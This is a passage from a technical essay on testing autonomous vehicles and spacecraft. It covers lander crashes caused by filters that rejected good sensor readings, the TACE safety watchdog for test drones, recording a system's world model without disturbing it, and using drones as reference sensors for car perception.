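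The 40-metre figure is the mistake. If the speed may be wrong by 5 metres per second, a minute without readings adds 300 metres of uncertainty, and the limit should have grown to about 1,200 metres. The altimeter's readings would then have passed the test when they resumed. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) first recommends an accurate figure for the filter's uncertainty. It also recommends a command that overrides the rejection test, and a way to reset the uncertainty without changing the estimate.

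NASA reports that no failure had ever been attributed to the extended Kalman filters on its crewed and robotic missions, so the technique has a strong record when experienced teams use it. But an override command helps only if an operator has time to use it. Schiaparelli fell through the atmosphere in about five minutes, less time than a radio signal takes to travel from Mars to Earth and back.

A wider limit would not necessarily have saved ispace's lander. A 3-kilometre cliff exceeds even a 1,200-metre limit, and it changes the correct reading at once, however accurate the estimate was a second earlier. The software needs a map of the terrain along the route, or a limit that allows for cliffs. ispace also describes its estimate as a value "set in advance", so the software may have compared the reading with a planned altitude more than with a running prediction like the one in the example.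 Late data can trigger the same test, as *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out. At 50 metres per second, a reading that arrives five seconds late is off by 250 metres.

Schiaparelli's software made the same kind of comparison but started using the radar again, whereas ispace's software kept excluding the altimeter's readings. Both craft crashed. Both designs treated a disagreement as evidence against the sensor and never against the estimate, although a disagreement shows only that at least one of the two is wrong.

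### What the simulations left out

ESA's team had simulated Schiaparelli's whole descent many times, randomly varying the atmosphere, the sensors and other conditions. But the simulator's parachute model left out the pulsing of a parachute's open area at supersonic speed, so no number of runs could have revealed its effect. According to Tolker-Nielsen, that pulsing could by itself explain the fast rotation. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran a more detailed parachute model and found many cases in which the rotation exceeded the unit's limit.

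The original simulations had also shown that rotation above 150 degrees per second was possible, but nobody worked through the worst combinations of conditions around that case. The project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but that test would not have helped, because it was planned for below the speed of sound and the real parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound.

The hardware tests had the same gap. On the test bench, engineers checked only the inertial unit's electrical connections and the signs of its outputs. They couldn't subject it to realistic motion and watch how the navigation software responded. The mathematical model of the unit came from the prime contractor rather than the unit's manufacturer, and after the unit was delivered, nobody tested how it behaved at its limit.

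ispace had simulated many landings too, but for a different place. The lander was originally going to Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. The company changed the target to Atlas crater after its critical design review in February 2021, and Mehta dates the choice to just a month before the launch in December 2022. The simulations did not include the new site's terrain, ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said in The Hill's *Crash of private Japanese moon lander blamed on software, last-minute location switch*. The filter probably behaved well in the tests, because a plain gives it no reason to reject a working altimeter.

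### What the telemetry established

Schiaparelli transmitted data throughout its descent to the orbiter that had carried it to Mars. The additional data it stored on board to send after landing was lost in the crash, but what it transmitted was enough to reconstruct the chain of events from the parachute to the thrusters. ESA fed the erroneous attitude information into computer simulations of the control system, which reproduced the lander's behaviour, according to a statement reprinted in RocketSTEM's *Why did Schiaparelli crash during landing?* (2017).

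Investigators still had to rule out a broken rotation sensor. The inertial unit sat away from the craft's centre of gravity, so any rotation also showed up as acceleration. They calculated the rotation from the accelerometer data, a cross-check that the investigators in Tempe did not have, and the result agreed well with the gyroscope measurements.

For ispace's lander, the altitude readings could be checked against the Moon's known terrain. The measured altitude rose suddenly at the crater rim, which is strong evidence that the altimeter was right and the estimate wrong. A group of amateur radio observers who followed the lander's signals concluded independently in mid-May that it had gone into free fall. Their result supports the company's account of the final fall but gives no information about the filter.

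### When the altimeter is the problem

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. Its laser rangefinder should have supplied altitudes much earlier in the descent, but gave none until the craft was less than half a mile (800 metres) up, as Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports. The last telemetry came from 193 metres at a speed of 42 metres per second, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*. At that speed the ground was less than five seconds away. To stop in time, the engine would have had to slow the craft at 4.6 metres per second squared, nearly three times lunar gravity, on top of holding up its weight.

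ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system, and then considered two explanations for the late readings. The rangefinder might have pointed the wrong way, through faulty installation or an abnormal attitude, or it might have performed worse than expected. The company found no sign of the wrong pointing and so judged poor performance likely. This is an argument by elimination, and it leaves open whether the sensor deteriorated in flight or had never been good enough.

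An external task force later considered more than the sensor. Its seven recommendations, reported in ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026), include more resources for testing, better fault detection and recovery, and terrain-relative navigation, which locates a craft by comparing what it senses with a stored map.

The evidence against the sensor is more direct for IM-2, the second mission of the US company Intuitive Machines. Its lander, Athena, came down near the Moon's south pole on 6 March 2025 and tipped over. In an interview with Aerospace America (2025), the company's chief technology officer, Tim Crain, said the rangefinder had picked up noise even when its laser wasn't firing. With no laser pulse to reflect, such signals must come from a malfunction or interference, whatever the lander's altitude. Engineers suspected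 the detector but had not confirmed that it was the cause.

Athena hit the ground at 10 to 13 metres per second while its software estimated an altitude of about 400 metres. Schiaparelli and ispace's first lander had crashed after the opposite error, with altitude estimates that were too low. Removing the filter that rejects implausible readings would be a poor response to those earlier crashes, because the filter is useful against noise like Athena's. But a lander that has lost its altimeter also needs another source of altitude, since a filter can only reject bad readings.

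Athena's problems also went beyond a faulty sensor. In Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025), the company's chief executive also listed difficult terrain and lighting, and the tuning of the software that recognises craters. The lander used a stored map of craters to work out its horizontal position. Controllers spent three orbits trying to fix the rangefinder and could have kept the lander in orbit for up to 11 more days, but the Moon's rotation would have carried the flight path off the map. They chose to land while the map was still usable, despite the bad altimeter. For its next mission, the company planned a much larger crater map, 12 orbits before landing, and backup rangefinders from a different supplier.

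### Checking the stored map

A stored map can also be wrong, which can make a working sensor's correct readings seem wrong. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test such maps for small drones. Its map combines US government elevation data, with points 1 to 10 metres apart, and satellite images that a neural network divides into woodland, water, roads and buildings. The map can omit a narrow ridge or gully between two elevation points. If a gully is missing, the drone flies higher above the ground than intended and its camera may miss what it is looking for.

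The framework's tests progress from single software components to complete missions, from pure simulation through simulation with real hardware to outdoor flights, and from simple tasks on flat ground to harder ones on difficult terrain. The researchers applied the framework to a drone that must report the position of a person it has seen. The drone's software draws a line from the camera towards the person and finds where that line meets the map.

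In one simulated component test, the software returned the expected coordinates to within a fraction of a millimetre. The result shows that the geometry is right, but not that the map matches the land. The researchers then flew drones at a farm in Michigan, over a flat field and over a gully about 6 metres deep. With the camera aimed at a known point, the horizontal error averaged about 1.5 metres and reached 4.2 metres, while the elevation error stayed below 1 metre.

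The errors grew when the drone had to locate a person, and in some tests exceeded 10 metres. They came partly from the drone's estimate of its own altitude. The map put the flat field at 274 to 275 metres above sea level, but a drone standing on it reported 280 metres in one test and 270 and 272 in another on the same day. If a drone's altitude estimate is 5 metres too low and its camera points 45 degrees below the horizontal, it will place a person on flat ground 5 metres too close. At 20 degrees, the same altitude error puts the person almost 14 metres too close.

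The field had not moved between the tests, so the changes in the readings must have come from the drone. This doesn't prove that the map was right, since a constant map error would be the same in every test. An independently surveyed point on the ground would distinguish map error from drone error. At the gully, poor satellite positioning also caused a drone to repeatedly fly too far to the left and almost hit the trees.

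The framework's most relevant requirement for ispace's first lander would have been to run the complete landing software over the terrain of the actual route, including the crater rim. Lunar engineers can do that in simulation with maps made from orbit, but they can't rehearse the flight on site as the drone team could. The drone results cover one task and two aircraft of the same model. The team simulated flights over the Rocky Mountains, but its steepest real site was a 16-metre toboggan hill, where it had no permission to fly and tested from the ground.

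## Recording a military system's world model without disturbing it

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash and the lander crashes because the developers' software had saved or transmitted enough data. Testers on a military range usually work on a machine that another organisation built, and they need its records after every flight. They have to connect a recorder to the machine without changing the behaviour they want to measure.

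In 2010, Thomas Tenorio, a test analyst, presented a draft US defence roadmap for testing unmanned and autonomous systems. The draft, marked as not official policy, listed "Test system world models" among the tasks for 2011 to 2015, followed by the world models of teams of machines up to 2020 and of collaborating groups up to 2025. The needs collected from test staff included comparing a system's world model with ground truth, monitoring an unmanned aircraft in real time with minimal interference, and a small, light unit that would transmit an aircraft's position.

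The Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges, funded research in this field, later under the name Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test (AAIT). The systems it paid for include TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

### Between the autonomy software and the autopilot

The drones in the TACE trials had two layers of software. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable and flew it to a series of coordinates called waypoints. The autonomy software chose the waypoints based on its mission and world model. Normally it would send them straight to the autopilot, which would return telemetry, or data on the aircraft's own state.

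TACE runs a program between the autonomy software and the autopilot. The program monitors the commands sent to the autopilot and passes the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomy software (Thuloweit, 2019, *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*). A radio link connects the onboard program to a ground station with a data logger and displays for the test staff.

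According to *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018), the aircraft sends the ground station telemetry, the status of each safety limit, the progress of any corrective action, and "black-box data". It also reports whether the autonomy software or TACE is in control.

TACE therefore mainly records the autonomy software's inputs and outputs. If a drone turns away from a target, the log can show which data the software had received and which waypoint it chose next, but not whether the target was in the world model at that moment. Lutz and colleagues planned to explore white-box testing, which uses knowledge of the program's internal structure, in a later phase. One aim was to find out what data testers would need to evaluate the algorithms in real time.

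### A target that existed only in the data

TACE gives testers a lot of control over the input. A program on the ground simulates vehicles and other aircraft, the radio link carries the simulated objects to the drone, and an onboard program adds them to the data that reach the autonomy software. The drone flies in real wind, but the objects it responds to may be simulated. Military testers call such mixtures live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real people using real equipment, virtual means real people using simulated equipment, and constructive means that both are simulated.

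In one short scenario at Edwards Air Force Base in California, two small drones left a holding point together to search for a ground vehicle. The vehicle drove round a racetrack-shaped course that existed only in the simulation. One drone detected the vehicle and sent the position to the other drone, which flew over to join the first. This brought the two real aircraft closer together than the safety rules allowed, and TACE sent them to separate holding points.

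A simulated target gives anyone testing a world model an exact reference, because the simulator sets the target's position. Suppose the simulator places a vehicle 400 metres north of a landmark and the drone's world model lists it at 415 metres. The 15-metre error must come from the drone's software, its estimate of its own position, or a delay in the data, because the reference position has no measurement error. If the vehicle were moving at 10 metres per second, a half-second delay would explain 5 metres of the error. But this comparison requires access to the world model, which TACE's black-box log does not provide.

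The simulated vehicle also bypassed the real sensors. The drones carried a low-resolution camera, but it was for the human pilot and could not have filmed a simulated vehicle. The scenario could test how the software shared a target's position and responded to it, but not whether the software would have recognised a real vehicle on the ground. Testers can replace TACE's basic sensor simulation with more detailed models, which narrows the gap between simulated and real sensing. The Department of Defense warns in its 2025 guidebook that testers may overestimate a system if its components receive only ideal inputs, without the noise and delays of real hardware.

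### What the watchdog does

TACE's main purpose is to keep a test range safe while unpredictable software flies an aircraft over it. Before the flight, the test director sets limits and chooses a response to each violation. An onboard program called the watchdog compares the telemetry with these limits throughout the flight. If the aircraft breaks one, the watchdog takes control from the autonomy software and sends its own commands to the autopilot.

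The response may be to fly the aircraft to a holding point, or to pause the test while the director looks at the situation. The director can then resume the test, repeat it with changes or move on to another scenario. A human operator can also take over through the aircraft's original radio link.

At Edwards, the watchdog and the autonomy software ran on separate Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers. The watchdog would have kept running even if the autonomy software had crashed or used up all its computer's processing time.

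The watchdog relies on the aircraft's telemetry, which can be wrong. If the aircraft's position estimate is off by a kilometre, the watchdog will enforce a boundary a kilometre from the real one. The lander crashes show that errors of this size occur. TACE's design includes backup guidance and navigation, which might provide a second estimate, but Lutz and colleagues do not describe how the backup works.

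A takeover also interrupts the behaviour that the testers want to observe. In the two-drone scenario, nobody found out whether the drones would have avoided each other without help. Wider limits would let testers observe more of the autonomy software's behaviour, but at more risk to the aircraft. Faster aircraft also need a wider margin at the boundary, and the autonomy software makes no decisions inside that margin. If turning an aircraft away from a boundary takes three seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second needs a margin of 45 metres, while a jet at 250 knots (129 metres per second) needs almost 390 metres.

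### What the range trials showed

The Edwards campaign that Lutz and colleagues describe had ten scenarios of increasing difficulty, covering four kinds of violation: flying too close to another aircraft, losing the radio link, exceeding the aircraft's own limits (such as its maximum bank angle) and crossing a boundary. Lutz and colleagues concluded that TACE had reached technology readiness level 6 on the US government's nine-level scale, which means a prototype has worked in a relevant environment.

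That result concerns the watchdog and the simulation links. The autonomy software was a stand-in called the Autonomy Tool Kit, and the paper does not report how accurate its world model was. An earlier user, the Navy's Atlantic Test Range, used only TACE's boundary function and ran it on the ground as an aid for the drone's operator, to avoid installing an extra processor on the aircraft.

The Air Force's Emerging Technologies Combined Test Force flew TACE at Edwards from 26 to 28 February 2019. Thuloweit calls this the unit's first autonomy flight test, although Lutz and colleagues had reported the ten Edwards scenarios the year before. The aircraft was again a hand-launched drone called the Lynx, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Tests Fully Autonomous UAS Control System*. In July the unit moved on to a jet-powered aircraft about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long that could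 reach about 250 knots. Casem (2019) quotes the unit's chief engineer as saying the goal was to verify the "autonomy safety net".

In a later test at Duke Field in Florida, engineers set the autonomy software to fly a drone out of its permitted airspace. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disengaged the software and sent the drone to a safe point, ExecutiveGov reports. This is a sensible way to test a watchdog, because software that works correctly might not trigger it for weeks. The test gives no evidence about perception, because the engineers chose the misbehaviour themselves.

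### What the 2025 guidebook asks for

The Department of Defense's guidebook, published 15 years after the draft roadmap, still describes world models as difficult to observe and measure during evaluation. It recommends cognitive instrumentation, in which developers would build tools into the system to record its sensor readings, its internal representation of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Test staff would then change something in the surroundings and observe how the internal data changed.

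Such records would also help testers tell apart faults within perception. More training images might help a drone that overlooks trucks under camouflage nets, but would not fix a coding error that swaps left and right.

The guidebook lists several drawbacks but does not quantify them. Testers need specialised tools and skills, developers have to design and build the internal framework, and the volume of data may overwhelm analysts. Even a complete recording may not explain a neural network's behaviour.

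The guidebook's section on tools acknowledges that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation and refers readers to a survey of explainable AI, the research field that tries to make machine learning results understandable to people. It does cite TACE, through *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015), but in its chapter on runtime assurance, the practice of monitoring a system while it runs and stepping in when it becomes unsafe. The department had paid for a way to stop a misbehaving drone and had shown that it worked, but by the guidebook's account, the tools for examining the world model behind the misbehaviour were still missing.

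The terms "embedded" and "non-intrusive" often appear alongside "cognitive instrumentation". Embedded instrumentation is measuring hardware or software built into the system under test. Non-intrusive instrumentation does not noticeably change the system's timing or behaviour. An instrument can be cognitive, embedded and non-intrusive at once, but a program that copies the whole world model to disk ten times a second is embedded and may well be intrusive.

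### How much there is to record

Suppose a tester wants to know why a drone ignored a truck. The table gives estimates of the uncompressed data needed for one ordinary camera and one lidar.

| Data | Assumptions | Megabytes per second | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 3 bytes each, 30 images a second | 187 | Was the truck visible? |
| Lidar points | 1 million points a second, 16 bytes each | 16 | Did laser pulses reflect off it? |
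| Detections | 100 per image, 50 bytes each, 30 images a second | 0.15 | Did the detection algorithm find it? |
| World model | 50 objects, 100 bytes each, 10 updates a second | 0.05 | Was it there for the planner to use? |

The total is about 203 megabytes per second, or 730 gigabytes per hour of flight. Eleven such cameras, the number on Uber's car in Tempe, would produce about 2 gigabytes per second on their own.

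The world model accounts for only about 0.025% of the total. A 10-megabit-per-second radio link could transmit both the detections and the world model with capacity to spare, but it would need more than six days to send the raw data from a one-hour flight. Raw data therefore normally have to stay on board until the aircraft lands. Compression would help, but it uses processor time, and the usual methods discard fine detail. Since a neural network can react strongly to slight changes in an image, the compressed recording may not reproduce the error the tester is looking for.

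Recording less is risky at the start of a test programme, because nobody yet knows which variables matter. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend instrumentation that can be scaled down. Testers might record nearly everything in early trials, while the fielded system might record only a core set of channels, with the option of adding others after a mishap. They rule out relying on people to write down what happened. Two situations that an observer would describe in the same words can give the software different inputs, and no observer can see the software's intermediate steps.

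All these records need timestamps from a common clock. Suppose the clock in a jet's recorder is 50 milliseconds behind the range's tracking system. At 250 knots, the jet travels 6.4 metres in that time, so a perfect estimate of its own position would appear 6.4 metres wrong.

Each entry in the world model also needs two timestamps, one for when the sensor took the measurement and one for when the entry became available. If a camera image from 12.00 seconds produces an entry at 12.18 seconds, comparing that entry with the truth at 12.00 shows how accurately the software located the object. Comparing it with the truth at 12.18 shows how accurate the information was when the planner could first use it. For a truck moving at 20 metres per second, the two results can differ by 3.6 metres.

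### How a recorder can change the result

The guidebook notes that observing a running system typically adds some overhead. Recording takes processor time, memory and storage that the autonomy software may also need. The probe effect occurs when measuring a program changes its timing and therefore its behaviour.

A drone's camera might deliver an image every 100 milliseconds, and its perception software might take 92 milliseconds to process each one. A logging program that adds 12 milliseconds would raise the processing time to 104. The effect depends on how the software handles delays. If it processes images in order and skips one whenever it falls a full image behind, it loses one image in 26. If it is designed to discard any result that takes longer than 100 milliseconds, it loses every image.

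The recorder can also hide a fault. Suppose a drone's tracking software starts 50 milliseconds after each image, but the matching radar result arrives at 51 milliseconds. The tracker then uses the previous radar result, which is 100 milliseconds old, and places a target moving at 20 metres per second 2 metres behind its true position. If the recorder delays the tracker by 2 milliseconds, the new radar result arrives in time and the error disappears. The drone passes its test, but the error returns when the developers remove the recorder before delivery.

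Testers can check for a probe effect by running the same recorded sensor data through the system with the recorder on and then off. They compare the content and timing of the outputs, measured from outside the computer so that the measurement does not depend on the recorder. Outputs usually vary a little between runs anyway, so testers check whether the recorder adds to that variation. The result applies only to the load they tested. A street with 200 objects produces far more log entries than an empty runway, so a recorder that does not disturb the system over the runway may still disturb it over the street.

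### Where to attach the instrument

The choice of instrument determines how much of the internal state testers can record and how much they disturb the system.

| Method | What it records | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Software logging | Any data the developers choose to output, including the object list | Processor time, memory and storage |
| Low-overhead tracing, such as ros2_tracing | When messages pass and processing steps start and end | Typically microseconds per message |
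| Passive tap on a data bus | Everything the connected units send each other over that bus | Almost nothing, if engineers install it properly |
| Separate monitoring hardware, such as R2U2 | The signals sent to it, or its verdicts on them | Little, if those signals already leave the computer |
| Program in the command path, such as TACE | Inputs, commands and telemetry | Adds a step to every exchange and can take control |

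Of these methods, only software logging can record the whole world model in any design, and it is easiest where programs already exchange their results as messages. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's UxAS software, which the TACE team adopted as a common platform, each function runs as a separate service that exchanges messages with the others and can subscribe to all messages of a given type. Lutz and colleagues explain that UxAS can also pass its internal messages to outside programs. A recorder could receive them this way without changes to the perception code, although the computer would still have to copy and transmit every message.

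Tracing adds less delay because it leaves out the messages' contents. Small instructions at fixed points in the program write a time and an identifier into memory, and another process saves them to disk later. ros2_tracing does this for ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. Its developers, Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, reported in 2022 that switching on all its ROS 2 instrumentation delayed a message by 0.0033 milliseconds on average. If an image on the imaginary drone led to ten messages in a row, tracing would add about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 12 for the logger. However, the average is a poor guide to the worst case, and a trace can show that the tracker ran late but not where it placed the truck.

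A data bus is a shared connection over which an aircraft's computers and sensors exchange data. Engineers can attach a passive tap that copies the signals and never transmits. MIL-STD-1553, a standard for military aircraft buses that dates from the 1970s, provides for such a device, called a bus monitor. But a MIL-STD-1553 bus carries only 1 megabit per second, far too little for video, and even the small world model in the estimate above would use 40% of its capacity. If a developer sent the world model over the bus only so that testers could record it, the extra traffic might delay other messages, which would be a probe effect even though the tap itself is passive.

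NASA's R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) checks signals while the system runs, using rules engineers write about what should happen and when. For example, a rule might require the altitude to exceed 20 metres within 10 seconds of a take-off command. R2U2 can run on its own field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, so that it takes no processor time from the autonomy software. It can also run as ordinary software, but if it shares a computer with the autonomy software, it competes for processor time as any logger would. R2U2 is built more to check signals than to store them, so testers who want the full history still need a recorder.

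TACE is the most intrusive of the five by design, because it has to be able to stop an aircraft as well as monitor it. Every waypoint and telemetry message passes through it. Lutz and colleagues do not report how much delay this adds. A few milliseconds would hardly matter for waypoints that change every few seconds, but might matter in a system that corrects its path many times a second.

### When the world model never leaves the computer

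The least intrusive passive taps may miss the world model. Many designs run perception and planning on the same computer and keep the object list in shared memory. Camera data go in over one cable and steering commands come out over another, but no cable carries the object list. A bus tap on such a machine disturbs nothing, but it gives the tester only the kind of information found in TACE's black-box log.

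Testers can partly recover the missing data by replay. They record the inputs with a tap, run them through a copy of the software in a laboratory, and log everything there. If the copy follows the recorded times instead of a real clock, slow logging no longer changes the result. The tap also records the drone's real commands, and if the replay produces the same commands at the same times, its object list is probably close to the one the drone had in flight. Matching commands are strong evidence but not proof, because two different object lists can lead to the same command. Replay requires a copy of the software and a tap that can store 200 megabytes per second.

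It is more reliable to design the output in from the beginning. Porter and colleagues call for a built-in infrastructure for recording data, covering everything from the instruments inside the system to secure transmission and storage. They point out that this is easier in modular systems. If one module passes a list of detected objects to the next, engineers have a natural place to attach a recorder, and people can understand the record. Inside a single large neural network, it is unclear which of the many internal values are worth saving.

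Leaving a built-in recorder in the system after delivery also avoids the probe effect, because the recorder causes the same delays in service as it did in testing. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to record fewer channels once a system is in service. Removing channels speeds up the software, and as the radar example shows, a fault can appear in faster software that did not appear when it ran more slowly. A team that removes channels should therefore repeat some of its timing tests.

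### Who may look inside

None of these methods helps if the developer refuses access. The military programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered kept their decision software secret and, to protect their algorithms, refused to let anyone instrument the systems. Testers therefore could not learn how the software worked from either its design or its data.

They regard the remaining options as unacceptable, because exhaustive testing is impossible and fielding the system anyway means accepting an unknown risk to soldiers. They also admit that developers have good commercial reasons to refuse and that the Department of Defense has historically lost this argument. They advise writing the recording system into the formal requirements, which raises the issue before the department commits to a supplier.

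Security is another argument for secrecy. An enemy who read the recordings might reconstruct part of how the system works, and one who altered them might corrupt the evaluation or future training data. Porter and colleagues see these risks as a reason to secure the data at every stage rather than go without recordings.

A contract could ask for less than the full source code. For many tests, the object list would be enough if it came in a documented format and showed when each measurement was made and when it became available. Such a list reveals much less about the algorithms than the code does, but the developer's own software writes it. If that software prepares a separate copy for the testers, the copy may be tidier or more recent than the data the planner uses, whether by mistake or on purpose.

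Testers can check this if the connection can also send data into the system. Porter and colleagues suggest that the same instrumentation could insert data as well as record them, mainly so that systems can take part in exercises with simulated forces. A tester could use it to delete a truck from the list during a test flight. If the drone still flies towards the truck, the planner is getting its information from somewhere else, and the list is not the world model the tester needs. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could misuse the same connection, and would weigh that risk separately for each system.

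## A drone overhead as the reference for a car's sensors

Testers need a reference to find the errors in a recorded object list. On a military range, a simulator can supply one. In ordinary traffic, the drivers don't know they are part of a test, and nobody knows in advance where their cars will be.

In *Using Drones as Reference Sensors for Neural-Networks-Based Modeling of Automotive Perception Errors*, Krajewski and colleagues (2020) hovered a camera drone over the area that a lidar-based sensor system was observing and used the drone's video as the reference. They objected that common methods either couldn't measure road users who weren't taking part in the test or lost sight of vehicles behind other vehicles. From above, a lorry hides very little of the traffic around it, although trees and bridges can block the view.

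### Eight hours over an intersection

The team recorded a total of eight hours of traffic at an intersection with the drone and the lidar system simultaneously. A battery-powered drone can record for only about 20 minutes at a time, according to *High-Precision Digital Traffic Recording with Multi-LiDAR Infrastructure Sensor Setups* (Kloeker, Geller and colleagues, 2020), a related study from the same institute at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. At that rate, eight hours of recording takes at least 24 flights.

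*Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes a drone test that is very probably this one. The test used a single lidar and a 4K drone camera whose pixels each covered 2 centimetres of ground. The software treated a lidar track and a drone track as the same vehicle if their centres were on average less than 1.5 metres apart.

For each matched vehicle, Krajewski's team compared the lidar system's estimate of the vehicle's state with the drone's. They described the differences with a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve for several quantities at once. Its mean gives the systematic error, such as a tendency to place cars too far forward. Its covariance matrix gives the spread of each error and how errors tend to occur together. A neural network calculated the mean and covariance matrix from the drone's estimate, so the modeled errors could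 differ between a slow car and a fast one.

The errors also persist over time. If the lidar system places a car 40 centimetres too far forward, it will probably make a similar error a tenth of a second later. The team therefore added an autoregressive model, which calculates each error partly from the one before. For example, a planner might compute speed from two positions 0.1 seconds apart, with position errors that have a spread of 0.40 metres. If a simulation made those errors independent, the computed speed would have a spread of 5.7 metres per second, and a steady car would appear to jerk back and forth. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.9, the spread would be 1.8 metres per second.

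The model covers only vehicles that both systems tracked, so it describes state errors and gives no rate of missed or falsely detected vehicles. The matching rule can also exclude large position errors. If the lidar system had placed a car 3 metres from its true position throughout, the rule would have rejected the match, and the model would have left out the largest error in the recording.

### How accurate the drone is

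Kloeker and colleagues calculated how large the errors in a drone reference can be. They placed four lidars around an intersection on a private test track, where two cars, two cyclists and two pedestrians moved for roughly 12 minutes. A commercially available DJI Phantom 4 Pro drone hovered about 100 metres above and filmed them in 4K at 25 frames per second.

The software corrected the video for the drone's movement in the wind and for lens distortion. It then matched the images to an orthophoto, an aerial photograph with a uniform scale and known map coordinates. A neural network marked the road users in each image, and a Kalman filter linked these detections into tracks. Finally, a smoothing algorithm refined each track using later images as well as earlier ones, which software in a moving car cannot do.

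| Source of error in the drone's positions | Size (cm) |
|---|---|
| Ground covered by one pixel of the video | 3.5 |
| Ground covered by one pixel of the orthophoto | 10 |
| Movement left over after steadying the video | Up to 7 |
| Time difference of up to 25 milliseconds, at 23 km/h | Up to 16 |

Kloeker and colleagues add these up and put the accuracy at 13.5 to 36.5 centimetres. The upper figure assumes that every error is as large as possible and points in the same direction, so a typical error should be smaller. But their cars were slow, and at 50 kilometres per hour the same time difference alone would contribute 35 centimetres.

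The table has no entry for vehicle height. Matching a video to a flat photograph treats everything in the video as lying on the ground, so a car's roof appears further from the point below the drone than it is. With the drone at 100 metres, the roof of a car 1.5 metres high and 40 metres to the side shifts outwards by about 60 centimetres. For a lorry 4 metres high at the same distance, the shift is 1.7 metres. Software can correct this if it knows the vehicle's height, and the Aachen software may have done so.

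The study concludes that combining the lidars makes tracking accurate to within a few centimetres. The simulation could show this because its reference was exact, but on the track the drone was too inaccurate to confirm it for any single measurement. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but if the orthophoto is 10 centimetres out of place, the average will be too.

A drone's measurements can also be tested against a more accurate reference. *Accuracy Characterization of the Vehicle State Estimation from Aerial Imagery* (2020) compares vehicle positions and motion from drone images with measurements from high-grade reference sensors. One car carrying such sensors is enough for this check, and the drone can then measure cars without them.

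### Putting both recordings on one clock

As in the earlier jet example, a clock error looks like a position error. If a car approaches the system under test at a closing speed of 30 metres per second and the reference clock is 50 milliseconds off, the position error is 1.5 metres. Under the rule Hoss describes, that error alone would prevent a match, and the tester would count one missed car and one phantom.

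A clock error causes a position error that grows with speed. The same 50 milliseconds would produce an error of 0.5 metres at 10 metres per second and none for a parked car. A shifted map would displace all three cars by the same distance. Plotting position error against speed therefore helps to tell the two apart, provided the recording contains a range of speeds.

It is better to prevent the offset. *CooperScene* (2026), a collection of recordings from several vehicles and roadside sensors, uses the Precision Time Protocol to keep the clocks of networked devices in step and electrical trigger signals to make sensors measure at the same moment. A drone in the air has no cable to carry such a signal. The aerial-imagery study instead filmed a light on a satellite receiver, so the video itself contained a time signal.

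Kloeker and colleagues instead aligned the recordings afterwards. They matched the two sets of tracks roughly by hand, then tried neighbouring video frames and kept the one that gave the smallest difference from the lidar data. This is practical, but if the lidar system had stamped every measurement 40 milliseconds late, the procedure would have shifted the drone data by one frame and hidden the error. To measure delays, a tester needs clocks synchronised independently of the results.

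The two systems also rarely measure at the same instants. Hoss describes interpolating the reference data to the times at which the system under test measured. This adds almost no error for a drone filming 25 images per second. Even if a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, linear interpolation between two images misplaces it by less than 2 millimetres. The beginning and end of a track are harder to compare. If the drone's track starts half a second before the lidar's, the tester has to decide whether to count that half-second as a missed detection or accept it as a short delay.

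### Putting both recordings on one map

A drone reports positions on a map, while a car reports them relative to itself. Comparing them requires converting one into the other, which depends on knowing the car's exact position and heading. A heading error of half a degree shifts the calculated position of an object 10 metres ahead by 9 centimetres sideways, and that of an object 80 metres ahead by 70 centimetres. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the car's sensors become less accurate with distance.

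*CooperScene* combined data from several vehicles and roadside sensors on one map. It converted all the data to local map coordinates, then applied iterative closest point, an algorithm that repeatedly pairs the points in one lidar cloud with the nearest points in another and moves the clouds to bring the pairs closer together. Aligning all the vehicles and roadside sensors jointly in space and time worked better than aligning each vehicle separately with the roadside sensors.

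The distance remaining between paired points after alignment is used as the accuracy figure, but it measures how closely the sensors agree with each other. If a car misjudges its own position by a metre, the algorithm can still move its point cloud to fit the others. That is fine for a dataset about detecting pedestrians, but in a test of the car's own positioning, the alignment would remove the error the tester was looking for.

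### Deciding which object is which

Once time and coordinates are aligned, the tester matches reported objects to reference objects. The pairing method described earlier, based on the distance between centres, can fail for long vehicles. A car following a 12-metre lorry may detect only the last 4 metres of it, while a drone sees the full length. The centres of the two boxes are then 4 metres apart, so a test with a 2-metre threshold counts both a missed lorry and a false detection, even though the car located the rear of the lorry correctly.

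A common alternative, intersection over union, divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. It gives 0.33 here, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so it also fails. Comparing only the nearest edges would solve this case, whereas loosening the threshold for all objects would create false matches between neighbouring pedestrians. Testers can also require matched objects to have similar speeds or headings, which helps when two cyclists ride side by side in opposite directions.

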